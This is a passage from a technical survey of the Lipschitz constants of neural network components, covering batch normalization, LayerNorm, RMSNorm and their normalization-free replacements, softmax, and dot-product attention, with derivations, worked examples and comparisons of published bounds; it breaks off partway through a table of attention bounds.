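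Santurkar and colleagues compared VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. At each training step they moved along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. The gradient changed far less in the normalized network, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. To test the older explanation that normalization works by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, they added noise after the normalization layers and changed its mean and variance at every step. The network trained almost as well as it did without the noise.

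By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a normalization layer's input is the gradient at its output times the layer's Jacobian, whose norm is at most |γ|/√(σ² + ε). *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly says that the layer can shrink the gradient considerably when, for instance, γ is smaller than σ. When γ is larger, the layer may amplify the gradient.

The smoothing result also has limits as an explanation of training. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that the result depends on certain assumptions, and that a conclusion about the whole loss surface would require all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, including zero and negative ones. Santurkar and colleagues themselves note that one shouldn't expect a global bound on how fast the gradient changes.

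### Growth with depth

In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections. Changing the scale of the initial weights doesn't help, because normalization cancels that scale.

A rough calculation gives the rate for ReLU networks and large batches. After normalization, each unit's values across the batch roughly follow a standard normal distribution. The ReLU blocks a small change in about half the units, which halves the change's squared length. It also reduces the variance of the activations across the batch from 1 to

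1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34.

The next weight matrix multiplies both quantities by the same factor on average, and the next normalization brings the variance back to 1. The squared length of the change therefore grows by a factor of 0.5/0.34 ≈ 1.47 per layer, and its length by about 1.21. Over fifty layers, the length grows by a factor of about 14,000. This happens because ReLU outputs have a positive mean, which normalization subtracts before enlarging what is left, including the change. Without normalization, the right initial weights would keep the length of a typical change constant.

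In this setting batch normalization does affect the input-output Lipschitz constant, which must be at least as large as the factor by which a typical change to the input grows. Santurkar and colleagues varied the weights rather than the input and used much shallower networks, so their experiments don't contradict this result.

Skip connections largely remove the problem. *Graphs for deep learning representations* describes later work which found that, early in training, batch normalization biases residual networks towards their shallower paths and gives most blocks little influence. This happens because each branch adds a similar amount of variance to the signal on the skip connection, so the signal's standard deviation after l blocks is roughly proportional to √l. The normalization at the start of the next branch divides by this standard deviation, so the branch's effect on a small change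 at the fiftieth block is about a seventh of what it is at the first. The squared length of a typical change then grows by a factor of roughly 1 + c/l at block l, for some constant c, and the product of these factors grows only as a power of the depth.

Batch-normalized networks can avoid exponential gradient growth even without skip connections. Alexandru Meterez and colleagues later constructed one with linear activations whose gradients provably stay bounded at any depth.

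## Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Transformers normalize every token with statistics computed from that token, not with stored averages like those of batch normalization. For a token x with D entries, layer normalization, or LayerNorm, computes

LN(x) = γ ∘ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own entries, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and γ, β and ε play the same roles as in batch normalization. RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction and computes γ ∘ x/√(q + ε), where q is the average of the squared entries. Language models such as LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek use RMSNorm (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers without Normalization*). Both layers process each token separately, so the Lipschitz constant for a single token is also the constant for a whole sequence, in both the Euclidean norm and the largest-token norm.

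The tokens (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have the same LayerNorm output, apart from the effect of epsilon. The layer is therefore ten times as sensitive near the smaller token. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, points out that this sensitivity depends on the spread of the entries, not their size. For example, (100, 100, 100) is a long vector with zero variance.

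### The Jacobian

Let P = I − 11ᵀ/D, where 1 is the vector of ones. This matrix subtracts the mean from every entry. Write y = Px and s = √(σ² + ε). Since σ² = ‖y‖²/D, the derivative of 1/s with respect to y is −y/(Ds³), and the product rule gives

J = (1/s) · diag(γ) · (P − yyᵀ/(Ds²)).

The matrix in the last brackets is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are easy to read off:

- It sends the vector of ones to zero, because adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the output.
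- It multiplies y by 1 − σ²/(σ² + ε) = ε/(σ² + ε). This is close to zero unless the variance is as small as epsilon, because stretching a token barely changes its normalized version.
- It leaves every direction orthogonal to both of these unchanged.

Its spectral norm is therefore at most 1, which gives

‖J‖ ≤ max |γᵢ|/√(σ² + ε) ≤ max |γᵢ|/√ε.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) and *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derive the same dependence on epsilon.

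A token with equal entries attains the last bound when all the γᵢ are equal. For such a token y = 0 and s = √ε, so J = γP/√ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the Lipschitz constant is about 316. In a token of 768 equal entries, raising one entry by 0.001 and lowering another by 0.001 changes each of the corresponding outputs by 0.316.

Unequal γᵢ hardly change this. Row i of diag(γ)P has length |γᵢ|√(1 − 1/D), and the spectral norm of a matrix is at least the length of its longest row. For D = 768, LayerNorm's exact Lipschitz constant is therefore within 0.07% of max |γᵢ|/√ε.

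RMSNorm has the same Jacobian as LayerNorm, with I in place of P, x in place of y, and q in place of σ². It is most sensitive at the zero token, where J = diag(γ)/√ε, so its constant is exactly max |γᵢ|/√ε. At (100, 100, 100) with γ = 1, LayerNorm can magnify a small change by a factor of 316, while RMSNorm shrinks it at least a hundredfold. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's constant is finite by bounding each squared entry of the Jacobian by 2/ε. Summing the squared entries and taking the square root gives a bound of D√(2/ε), which is √2 · D times the exact constant.

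The Lipschitz constant also depends on where epsilon is added. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) lists √D · max |γᵢ|/√ε for both layers, because it adds epsilon to the sum of squares rather than to their average. With D = 768 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the constant is about 8,800.

The Lipschitz constant of two composed normalization layers can be as large as the product of their individual constants. If β = 0 and γ = 1, LayerNorm maps a token with equal entries, where it is most sensitive, to the zero token, where it is equally sensitive. Two LayerNorms in a row then have a constant of exactly 1/ε, or 100,000 for ε = 10⁻⁵. A β whose entries vary prevents this by moving the first layer's output away from the sensitive point.

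### Without epsilon

Take a non-zero vector z with mean zero and variance σ_z², and normalize tz and −tz for some small t > 0. With γ = 1, LayerNorm multiplies both by 1/√(t²σ_z² + ε), so it also multiplies the distance between them by

1/√(t²σ_z² + ε).

As t shrinks to zero, this factor approaches 1/√ε if ε is positive. If ε is zero, the factor is 1/(tσ_z), which grows without limit. In that case the two inputs converge, but each normalized output has length √D for every t > 0, so the outputs stay 2√D apart and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The same pair of inputs proves the result for RMSNorm, and for any other γ that doesn't map z to zero.

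When each token has only two entries, LayerNorm without epsilon outputs (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on which entry is larger. Its Jacobian is zero wherever it exists, but LayerNorm is still not Lipschitz, because the output jumps when the entries cross. The Jacobian formula for the Lipschitz constant doesn't apply here, because removing the tokens with equal entries splits the domain into two disconnected parts.

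Papers seem to disagree about whether LayerNorm is Lipschitz because the answer depends on whether the formula includes a positive epsilon. Qi and colleagues state that it is not Lipschitz, using a formula that divides by the standard deviation alone. Kim and colleagues include epsilon and prove that it is Lipschitz. Ye, Ma and colleagues, in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), state that LayerNorm is Lipschitz with epsilon and not Lipschitz without it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) warns that the layer may break a network's Lipschitz continuity, while *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) fixes a positive epsilon before proving that its transformers are Lipschitz in their weights.

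Qi and colleagues report that a single LayerNorm could destabilize training without learning-rate warmup, and they attribute this to zero-variance inputs that make the Jacobian infinite. With an epsilon in the denominator, the Jacobian is always finite, so the cause would have to be a large slope. Their comparison is also uneven because they leave the epsilon out of LayerNorm but include one in their proposed attention layer, which also normalizes its vectors and has a finite bound containing 1/√ε. LayerNorm with an epsilon is Lipschitz as well.

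### Bounds in the maximum norm

Kim and colleagues work in the maximum norm and get

((D² − 2)/D) · max |γᵢ|/√ε,

which they call loose. Ye and colleagues simplify the factor (D² − 2)/D to D. For D = 768, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, both come to about 243,000.

Much of this can be avoided with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the absolute values in a row of D numbers sum to at most √D times the row's Euclidean norm. That norm is at most the matrix's spectral norm, so the Euclidean result gives a maximum-norm bound of √D · max |γᵢ|/√ε, about 8,800 in the same example.

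Most of the looseness in Kim and colleagues' bound comes from one term of the Jacobian, the largest |yᵢ| times the sum of all |yⱼ|, divided by the sum of the squares. They bound this term by D − 2 and conjecture that its maximum is 2(D − 1)/D, just under 2. A counterexample with D = 101 disproves the conjecture. If one entry is 1, 55 entries are −0.1 and 45 are 0.1, the mean is zero and the term equals 11/2 = 5.5. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the term is at most (1 + √D)/2, which is about 5.52 for D = 101, so this example is close to the maximum.

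The choice of norm affects how these factors combine with others. In their bound for a whole transformer layer, Ye and colleagues multiply two LayerNorm factors by the spectral norms of the feed-forward weights, which are Lipschitz constants in the Euclidean norm. The LayerNorm factors are still valid because they exceed the Euclidean constant, but each is D times too large. For D = 768, the two together inflate the bound by a factor of about 590,000.

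### Tokens with a minimum variance

The value 316 describes tokens whose entries are almost identical. If every token has variance at least v, the constant is at most

max |γᵢ|/√(v + ε).

With γ = 1, this is about 1 for v = 1 and about 10 for v = 0.01. It also shows that epsilon can be zero as long as v is positive.

The bound needs its own proof, because the set of tokens with variance at least v isn't convex. The straight line between two of them can pass through tokens with lower variance. Consider two mean-subtracted tokens of lengths a and b at an angle θ. The squared distance between them is

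(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − cos θ).

If two inputs to LayerNorm each have variance at least v, and a and b are those inputs after their means are subtracted, the squared distance between a and b is (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Normalization keeps θ and multiplies each length by at most k = 1/√(v + ε), so it multiplies the second term by at most k². The same limit holds for the first term because the normalized length increases with the original length at a rate of at most k. Subtracting the means doesn't increase the distance between the inputs, so LayerNorm multiplies that distance by at most k before applying γ, and by at most k · max |γᵢ| after.

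For RMSNorm, *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption that every token has length at least R. Without epsilon, the Lipschitz constant is then √D · max |γᵢ|/R.

Near a known input, one can prove a minimum variance. A token's standard deviation is ‖y‖/√D, so moving the token by a distance δ lowers its standard deviation by at most δ/√D. For D = 768, γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, moving the token by a distance of 1 leaves a standard deviation of at least 0.96, so the local Lipschitz constant is at most 1.04. Deeper in the network, δ has to come from a bound on how far the earlier layers can move the token. Once that bound reaches √768 ≈ 28, the guaranteed variance is zero and the bound on the constant returns to 316.

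#### Measured variances

Buehlmaier tested the effect of small variance in a transformer that has 32 entries per token and applies the same block repeatedly. As the tokens entering the normalization layers shrank, the local Lipschitz constant of the block's learned part rose from 0.24 to 981. The constant multiplied by the smallest token standard deviation stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so the local formula describes the whole block well, even though the block also contains attention and feed-forward layers. This model adds the encoded input again at every step. When Buehlmaier kept that input at its usual size and shrank only the rest, the standard deviation stayed near 0.8 or above and the constant levelled off near 4.

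The token with the least variance determines the local Lipschitz constant for a sequence, so an average over tokens can hide a large constant. Zhu and colleagues plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in three trained networks, for images, speech and image generation. Tokens with less variance had steeper lines, as the formula predicts, and deeper layers tended to have larger standard deviations. That suggests the local constant is smaller deeper in the network, but the plots cover only a sample of typical inputs and don't establish a minimum standard deviation.

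Theory about the growth of activations doesn't supply a minimum either. Kan, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, compare two designs. With normalization only at the start of each branch, their limit on the size of the activations grows exponentially with depth, even with weight decay. Adding a second normalization at the end of the branch reduces this to linear growth, and the variance then grows at most with the square of the depth. These are upper limits on variance, whereas a Lipschitz bound requires a lower one. (Normalization also bounds the length of each token it outputs, which will help with attention.)

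### CenterNorm

Dropping the division removes the problem altogether. The CenterNorm layer of Qi and colleagues computes

CN(x) = γ ∘ (D/(D − 1)) · (x − μ) + β.

This is a linear map plus a shift. Its Lipschitz constant is at most D/(D − 1) · max |γᵢ|, with equality when all the γᵢ are equal. For D = 768 and γ = 1, the constant is 1.0013, and fifty such layers contribute a factor of 1.07. Qi and colleagues added D/(D − 1) as a heuristic to compensate for the direction that centering removes. Without it, the constant for γ = 1 would be exactly 1, because centering never lengthens a vector.

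A CenterNorm layer no longer controls the size of its input, so a token ten times as large gives a centered output ten times as large. LipsFormer has to keep activations in range through other changes, including small branch weights, a different initialization and a different form of attention. The version based on Swin Transformer, an existing vision model, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet image classification without warmup. That figure reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of CenterNorm on accuracy.

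Related experiments suggest that a linear replacement isn't enough in an otherwise standard transformer. Zhu and colleagues replaced every LayerNorm in a vision transformer with a learned rescaling, without centering. Training reached 61.0% and then diverged.

### Elementwise functions

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the input-output plots of deeper LayerNorms resemble the S-shaped curve of tanh. A similar shape follows from the formula for RMSNorm. If the squares of the other entries sum to a fixed c and epsilon is negligible, RMSNorm maps xᵢ to √D · xᵢ/√(xᵢ² + c) before multiplying by γᵢ. This function is nearly linear when |xᵢ| is small and levels off when |xᵢ| is large.

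Their replacement, dynamic tanh, applies a fixed curve to every entry:

DyT(x) = γ ∘ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number for the layer. The Jacobian is diagonal, and tanh is steepest at zero, so the constant is exactly |α| · max |γᵢ| in every p-norm. Training usually starts at α = 0.5 and γ = 1, which gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the best starting values of α were 0.2 in attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere.

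During training, α roughly follows one over the standard deviation of all the layer's activations. If the activations are typically small, α can become large, so the Lipschitz constant isn't bounded in advance. But we can compute it from the weights alone, and limiting α and γ is enough to cap it. It also depends on the typical scale of the layer, whereas LayerNorm's constant depends on the least varied token that could occur.

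Accuracy is close to that of normalized networks. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the two vision transformers and training loss for the LLaMA models. The original vision models use LayerNorm, and the original LLaMA models use RMSNorm.

| Model | Original normalization | Dynamic tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Vision transformer, large | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 1.59 | 1.60 |
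| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The language models needed a learned scale after the embedding layer and some extra tuning of α. Dynamic tanh did slightly worse than LayerNorm in the largest image generator, and preliminary tests suggest that it works poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets. In all these runs α and γ were free to grow, so the results don't show what accuracy would remain under a fixed Lipschitz limit.

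In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for functions that work better than tanh and chose the error function. Their layer, Derf, computes γ ∘ erf(αx + s) + β, where s is a learned shift. erf is steepest at zero, where its slope is 2/√π, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 1.13 · |α| · max |γᵢ|. On a small GPT-2 language model, Derf matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, while dynamic tanh reached 2.97.

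Their search also tests whether a finite Lipschitz constant makes these layers trainable. The accuracies below are for the base vision transformer. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest slope times |α| · max |γᵢ|.

| Function | Largest slope | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| erf(x) | 1.13 | 82.8% |
| tanh(x) | 1 | 82.6% |
| x/√(x² + 1) | 1 | 82.3% |
| x, clipped to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 82.3% |
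| sign(x) · (1 − exp(−√\|x\|)) | infinite | 82.4% |
| sign(x) · \|x\|^(2/3), clipped to between −1 and 1 | infinite | 82.1% |

LayerNorm itself scored 82.3%. The last two functions are infinitely steep at zero, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant, yet they trained about as well as the others. The unclipped function x has slope 1 everywhere and failed to train. Slow growth for large inputs therefore seems to matter more for training than a bounded slope near zero. A certificate still requires the bounded slope, so a function that trains well can't necessarily be certified.

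The function x/√(x² + 1) has the shape derived above from RMSNorm. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) studies a version with learned parameters and finds that it matches normalization's treatment of outliers more closely than dynamic tanh does. The function's lower accuracy in the search suggests that imitating normalization more closely isn't an advantage in itself.

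An S-shaped function removes the Lipschitz constant's dependence on epsilon only if it replaces the division by the root mean square. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes a layer that divides each token by its root mean square, then multiplies by 0.1 and applies tanh. At every token, the layer's Jacobian norm is at most a tenth of RMSNorm's. But its Lipschitz constant is still infinite without an epsilon in the division, and is about 32 with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. For normalized entries u of ordinary size, tanh(0.1u) is almost exactly 0.1u, so most of the tenfold reduction is a rescaling that larger weights in the next layer can undo.

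## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The normalization and feed-forward layers of a transformer process each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It replaces every token with a weighted average over the whole sequence and computes the weights from the tokens themselves. Because these weights depend on the input, standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

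### Queries, keys and values

The weights come from softmax, a function that turns scores u₁, …, uₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(u)ᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)).

For example, softmax turns the scores 0 and ln 3 into the weights 1/4 and 3/4. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights. With only two scores, the first weight is the sigmoid of the first score minus the second.

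Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer around dot-product attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Three learned matrices turn each token xᵢ into a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights Pᵢⱼ, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ.

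Dividing the scores by √d keeps them moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d, and large scores would push softmax into regions where its gradient is tiny. Because √d is a constant, dividing by it does not affect whether the layer is Lipschitz.

One such computation is called a head. Multi-head attention runs several heads with separate matrices, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. The original transformer used eight heads of 64 entries each for tokens with 512 entries. Models that generate text also use masking, which sets some scores to −∞ so that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

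### Softmax has constant 1/2

Softmax itself is well behaved. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every p-norm. If s is the vector of weights, the Jacobian has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ 1/2,

because the weights other than sᵢ sum to 1 − sᵢ. This proves the bound for the maximum norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its column sums obey the same limit, which covers p = 1. A standard inequality bounds the operator norm for any p in between by a weighted geometric mean of these two, so it is also at most 1/2.

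For p = 1 and the maximum norm, the operator norm of softmax's Jacobian is 1/2 whenever one weight is 1/2. The scores (ln(n − 1), 0, …, 0) produce such a weight, but the Euclidean operator norm there is only n/(4(n − 1)), or about 0.28 for n = 10. For every p strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean case p = 2, reaching 1/2 requires two weights of 1/2 and zeros everywhere else. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so with more than two scores the norm approaches 1/2 without reaching it. Nair took ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20, and measured a ratio of 0.49999995. With only two scores, the norm is 1/2 when they are equal.

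*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) had already proved the upper bound for the Euclidean norm, and Nair objects that its argument for tightness uses a weight vector with exact zeros. The objection is correct but easy to repair, since softmax can come as close to that vector as one likes. Luo and colleagues also derive 1/2, and correct the value of 1 that Gouk and colleagues had given. According to Nair, many papers use 1, which is a valid but loose bound, and one uses 1/4, which is too small to be a bound at all. (The largest possible single entry of the Jacobian is 1/4.)

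Trained models come close to the worst case. When Nair applied small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, the largest ratios were 0.4999 and 0.4995.

### Weights that multiply the input

In dot-product attention, the values grow with the tokens, and the scores are quadratic in the tokens, so doubling every token quadruples every score. The composition rule would give attention a finite Lipschitz constant if the values were fixed vectors and the scores had a finite constant, but neither condition holds.

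*Neural Flows* (2021) gives the relevant rule for products. Between inputs x and y, the product f · g changes by at most

(|f(x)| · Lip(g) + |g(y)| · Lip(f)) · ‖x − y‖.

A product of two Lipschitz functions has a finite Lipschitz constant when both factors are bounded. If one factor is unbounded, the product may have no finite constant. For example, the factors of x₁ · sigmoid(x₂) have Lipschitz constants 1 and 1/4, but the slope of the product with respect to x₂ at x₂ = 0 is x₁/4, which has no upper limit.

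The similar function x · sigmoid(x), the SiLU activation, is Lipschitz even though x is unbounded. Its slope is sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid′(x), and sigmoid′(x) shrinks exponentially as x moves away from zero, which keeps the second term bounded. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the slope between −0.0998 and 1.0998, so the constant is about 1.1. The two-variable function is not Lipschitz because x₁ can grow while x₂ stays where the sigmoid is steepest.

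Attention on two tokens has the same weakness. If each token is a single number and all weights are 1, the first output is

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) · sigmoid(x₁(x₁ − x₂)).

At x₁ = 0 the sigmoid's argument is 0 for every x₂, so the sigmoid stays at its steepest point as x₂ grows. The slope with respect to x₁ is then 1/2 + x₂²/4. The square appears because the sigmoid multiplies x₂, and x₂ also sets how fast the score changes with x₁. The same difficulty arose with an LSTM's forget gate and cell state.

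### The proof in one dimension

Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any p-norm by finding a Jacobian entry that can be arbitrarily large. Let the tokens be single numbers x₁, …, x_N, and let a be the product of the query and key weights, which must not be zero. Leaving out the value weight, which only rescales the result, the output at position i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ).

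When xᵢ moves, the score of each token j changes at some rate rⱼ. By the softmax Jacobian, the token's weight then changes at rate Pᵢⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), where r̄ is the average of the rates under the current weights. These weight changes make fᵢ change at rate Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), which is the covariance between the tokens and the rates.

The score a xᵢ xⱼ of any other token changes at rate a xⱼ. Token i's own score is a xᵢ², which changes at rate 2a xᵢ. Substituting these rates, and adding Pᵢᵢ for the direct effect of moving xᵢ, gives

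∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + a · Varᵢ + a Pᵢᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ),

where Varᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ² − fᵢ² is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights.

Set xᵢ = 0. Every score for token i is then zero, so it attends to all N tokens equally, whatever their values. The last term vanishes and the entry becomes

1/N + a · (variance of the tokens).

Spreading the other tokens apart makes this variance arbitrarily large without changing the weights. The operator norm induced by any p-norm is at least as large as the absolute value of every entry of the matrix, so the Jacobian norm is unbounded and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. If a is negative, the entry tends to −∞ and the conclusion is the same. The number of tokens stays fixed, and two are enough. With a single token, attention returns that token's value, which is a linear function of the token.

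For the tokens (0, R, −R) with a = 1, the variance is 2R²/3, and the entry is

(2R² + 1)/3.

This is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The table shows what happens for R = 100 as the first token moves away from zero while the other two stay fixed.

| First token | First output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,667 |
| 0.01 | 57.5 | 4,244 |
| 0.05 | 99.3 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.5 |

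At zero, the contributions of the two distant tokens cancel. Moving 0.05 toward the token at 100 gives that token almost all the weight. The output is a weighted average, so it can't exceed 100, and its slope falls toward zero as softmax saturates. Increasing R makes this jump taller and narrower.

With longer tokens, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. Let B = W_QᵀW_K/√d, so that the score is xᵢᵀBxⱼ. At xᵢ = 0, the derivative of output i with respect to xᵢ is

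W_V/N + W_V C Bᵀ,

where C is the covariance matrix of the tokens. Place three tokens at 0, Rv and −Rv, where v is a direction that neither W_V nor B sends to zero. The second term then grows like R². Such a direction exists unless W_V or B is itself zero.

Kim and colleagues assume only that W_Q and W_K are non-zero, which is slightly too weak to rule out a global Lipschitz constant. If queries can be non-zero only in their first entry and keys only in their second, every score is zero even though both matrices are non-zero. Attention then averages the values, which is a linear map and therefore Lipschitz.

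### Biases, masks and more heads

Adding a bias to the queries changes which token attends uniformly, but the Jacobian is still unbounded. With unit weights and a query bias of 1, the token −1 has a query of zero. For the tokens (−1, R, −R), the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is 2R²/3 + 5/9, which is about 6,667 for R = 100. A bias on the keys has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

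Kim and colleagues' argument about biases assumes that W_Q has full rank, which guarantees that some token has a query of zero. But the query only has to be orthogonal to W_K v, the direction along which the distant keys lie. The tokens at Rv and −Rv then have equal scores that don't depend on R, so their weights stay fixed while the variance grows. If Bv is not zero, a token with such a query always exists.

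Masking doesn't help either, because the last token in the sequence still attends to all the others, and the zero token in the proof can be the last one. A skip connection doesn't help, because if x + f(x) had a finite constant K, then subtracting x would give f a constant of at most K + 1.

For multi-head attention, Kim and colleagues argue that the output is a linear combination of the heads, so the layer has no Lipschitz constant if one head has none. This holds only if the heads don't cancel. If two heads are identical and W_O subtracts one's output from the other's, the layer outputs zero for every input and has Lipschitz constant 0. Heads can't cancel when W_O is invertible, and a square matrix with random entries almost always is. Multiplying the layer's output by the inverse of W_O then recovers every head's output, so a Lipschitz bound for the layer would imply one for each head.

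### Numerical checks

Kim and colleagues also searched for inputs that maximize the Jacobian norm of a multi-head layer with trained weights. The norm kept growing as the search continued, with some oscillation that they attribute to the optimizer. This suggests that the heads of a trained layer don't cancel each other's growth, although a finite search can't prove that the norm is unbounded.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether fixed-point iteration can invert the residual block x + c · f(x), where f is dot-product attention. Multiplying f by a small constant c never makes it a contraction on all inputs, so the earlier guarantee that a residual block is invertible doesn't apply. They used eight randomly initialized heads, 64 tokens of 64 entries each, and c equal to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They set one token to zero, as in the proof, and drew the others at random. The iteration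 failed to recover the inputs, both with these random weights and with trained ones. When they replaced f with L2 attention, their distance-based alternative, the iteration succeeded for small enough c.

They point out that the lack of a Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself rule out an inverse. Nor does the failed iteration, as the earlier block x + 2x showed. But for some weights a short calculation settles the question. Take two tokens x and −x with a = −1. The first output of attention is −x · tanh(x²) and the second is its negative, so the first output of the residual block is

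x · (1 − c · tanh(x²)).

For c = 0.9 this rises, falls and rises again as x increases from zero. The inputs (1, −1) and about (0.354, −0.354) both produce (0.315, −0.315), so no method could recover the input from the output.

### Bounded inputs

The theorem holds only if tokens can be arbitrarily large. If every token has length at most R, the inputs form a closed, bounded, convex set. The Jacobian is continuous on this set, so its norm has a finite maximum, which is the Lipschitz constant there. Limiting the size of the tokens is therefore one way to make attention Lipschitz, although Brau and colleagues write that the product of queries and keys must be avoided.

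Transformers usually limit the size of the inputs to attention, because a normalization layer comes before each attention layer or at the end of the preceding block. LayerNorm or RMSNorm with a positive epsilon, followed by dot-product attention, has a finite global Lipschitz constant even though attention alone does not.

Inputs at which attention is very steep are also unusual. Castin and colleagues prove that multiplying a fixed sequence of tokens by a growing factor R keeps the local Lipschitz constant bounded for almost every sequence. Growth like R² requires an exact coincidence, such as a token at zero or a tie for the highest score. At any given R, however, attention can also be steep near such a coincidence. In the example with R = 100, the slope is still above 4,000 when the first token is 0.01 away from zero.

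Kim and colleagues caution that a finite constant is of little use unless its size is known. The size depends on the range of the tokens, which can vary between layers because it depends on the parameters of earlier layers. They suggest passing each layer's input through a sigmoid to keep it in a fixed range, but warn that gradients could vanish where the sigmoid saturates.

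## Dot-product attention on bounded inputs

If every token has length at most R, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because the input space is finite and therefore bounded. In the Euclidean norm, the known bounds on the constant grow with R² and with the square root of the number of tokens n.

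As before, let B = W_QᵀW_K/√d, so that token i's score for token j is xᵢᵀBxⱼ. No score can exceed

s = ‖B‖R²

in absolute value, and most of the bounds on attention depend on R only through s.

### The √n theorem

Castin and colleagues prove that one attention head, applied to n tokens of length at most R, has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √((4n + 1)s² + n).

Their proof bounds the Jacobian. Move each token j by a small εⱼ, and write ‖ε‖ for the Euclidean size of the whole change. Let mᵢ be the average of the tokens under token i's attention weights, and Cᵢ their covariance matrix under the same weights. Output i then changes by W_V times the sum of three effects:

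- The values move, which contributes Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ.
- The keys move and change the scores, which contributes Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xᵢᵀBεⱼ).
- Token i's query moves, which contributes CᵢBᵀεᵢ.

Tokens in a ball of radius R have a weighted variance of at most R², so the query effect is at most s|εᵢ|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the value effect by √(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ|εⱼ|²) and the key effect by s√(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ|εⱼ|²).

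Squaring these limits and summing over i multiplies each |εⱼ|² by Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ, the total attention that token j receives. Let c be the largest such total. Over the whole sequence, the value effect is then at most √c · ‖ε‖, the key effect s√c · ‖ε‖, and the query effect s‖ε‖. Adding them gives a bound on the Jacobian norm:

‖W_V‖ · (√c + (√c + 1)s).

Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so c lies between 1 and n. Setting c = n gives a bound that holds for every input in the ball and accounts for the √n. The worst case resembles the layer that copies one token into all n positions.

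Castin and colleagues combine the three effects with a looser inequality. Their proof ends with n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1, so the published bound can be about twice as large as the one they prove. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, by Yudin and colleagues, improves the published bound to ‖W_V‖ · (√n + 2√n · s). For long sequences, this new bound is still weaker than the n + 1 version once s exceeds about 0.45.

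The example uses 1,024 tokens of length at most √768 ≈ 27.7, with ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖B‖ = 1/8, which gives s = 96. This value of ‖B‖ is the largest possible when W_Q and W_K have spectral norm 1 and keys have 64 entries. The table also includes an earlier bound by Hu and colleagues, which Yudin and colleagues quote. That bound grows with n(n + 1) times the squared Euclidean norm of the input.

| Bound | Value |
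|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| Castin and colleagues, as published | 10,600 |
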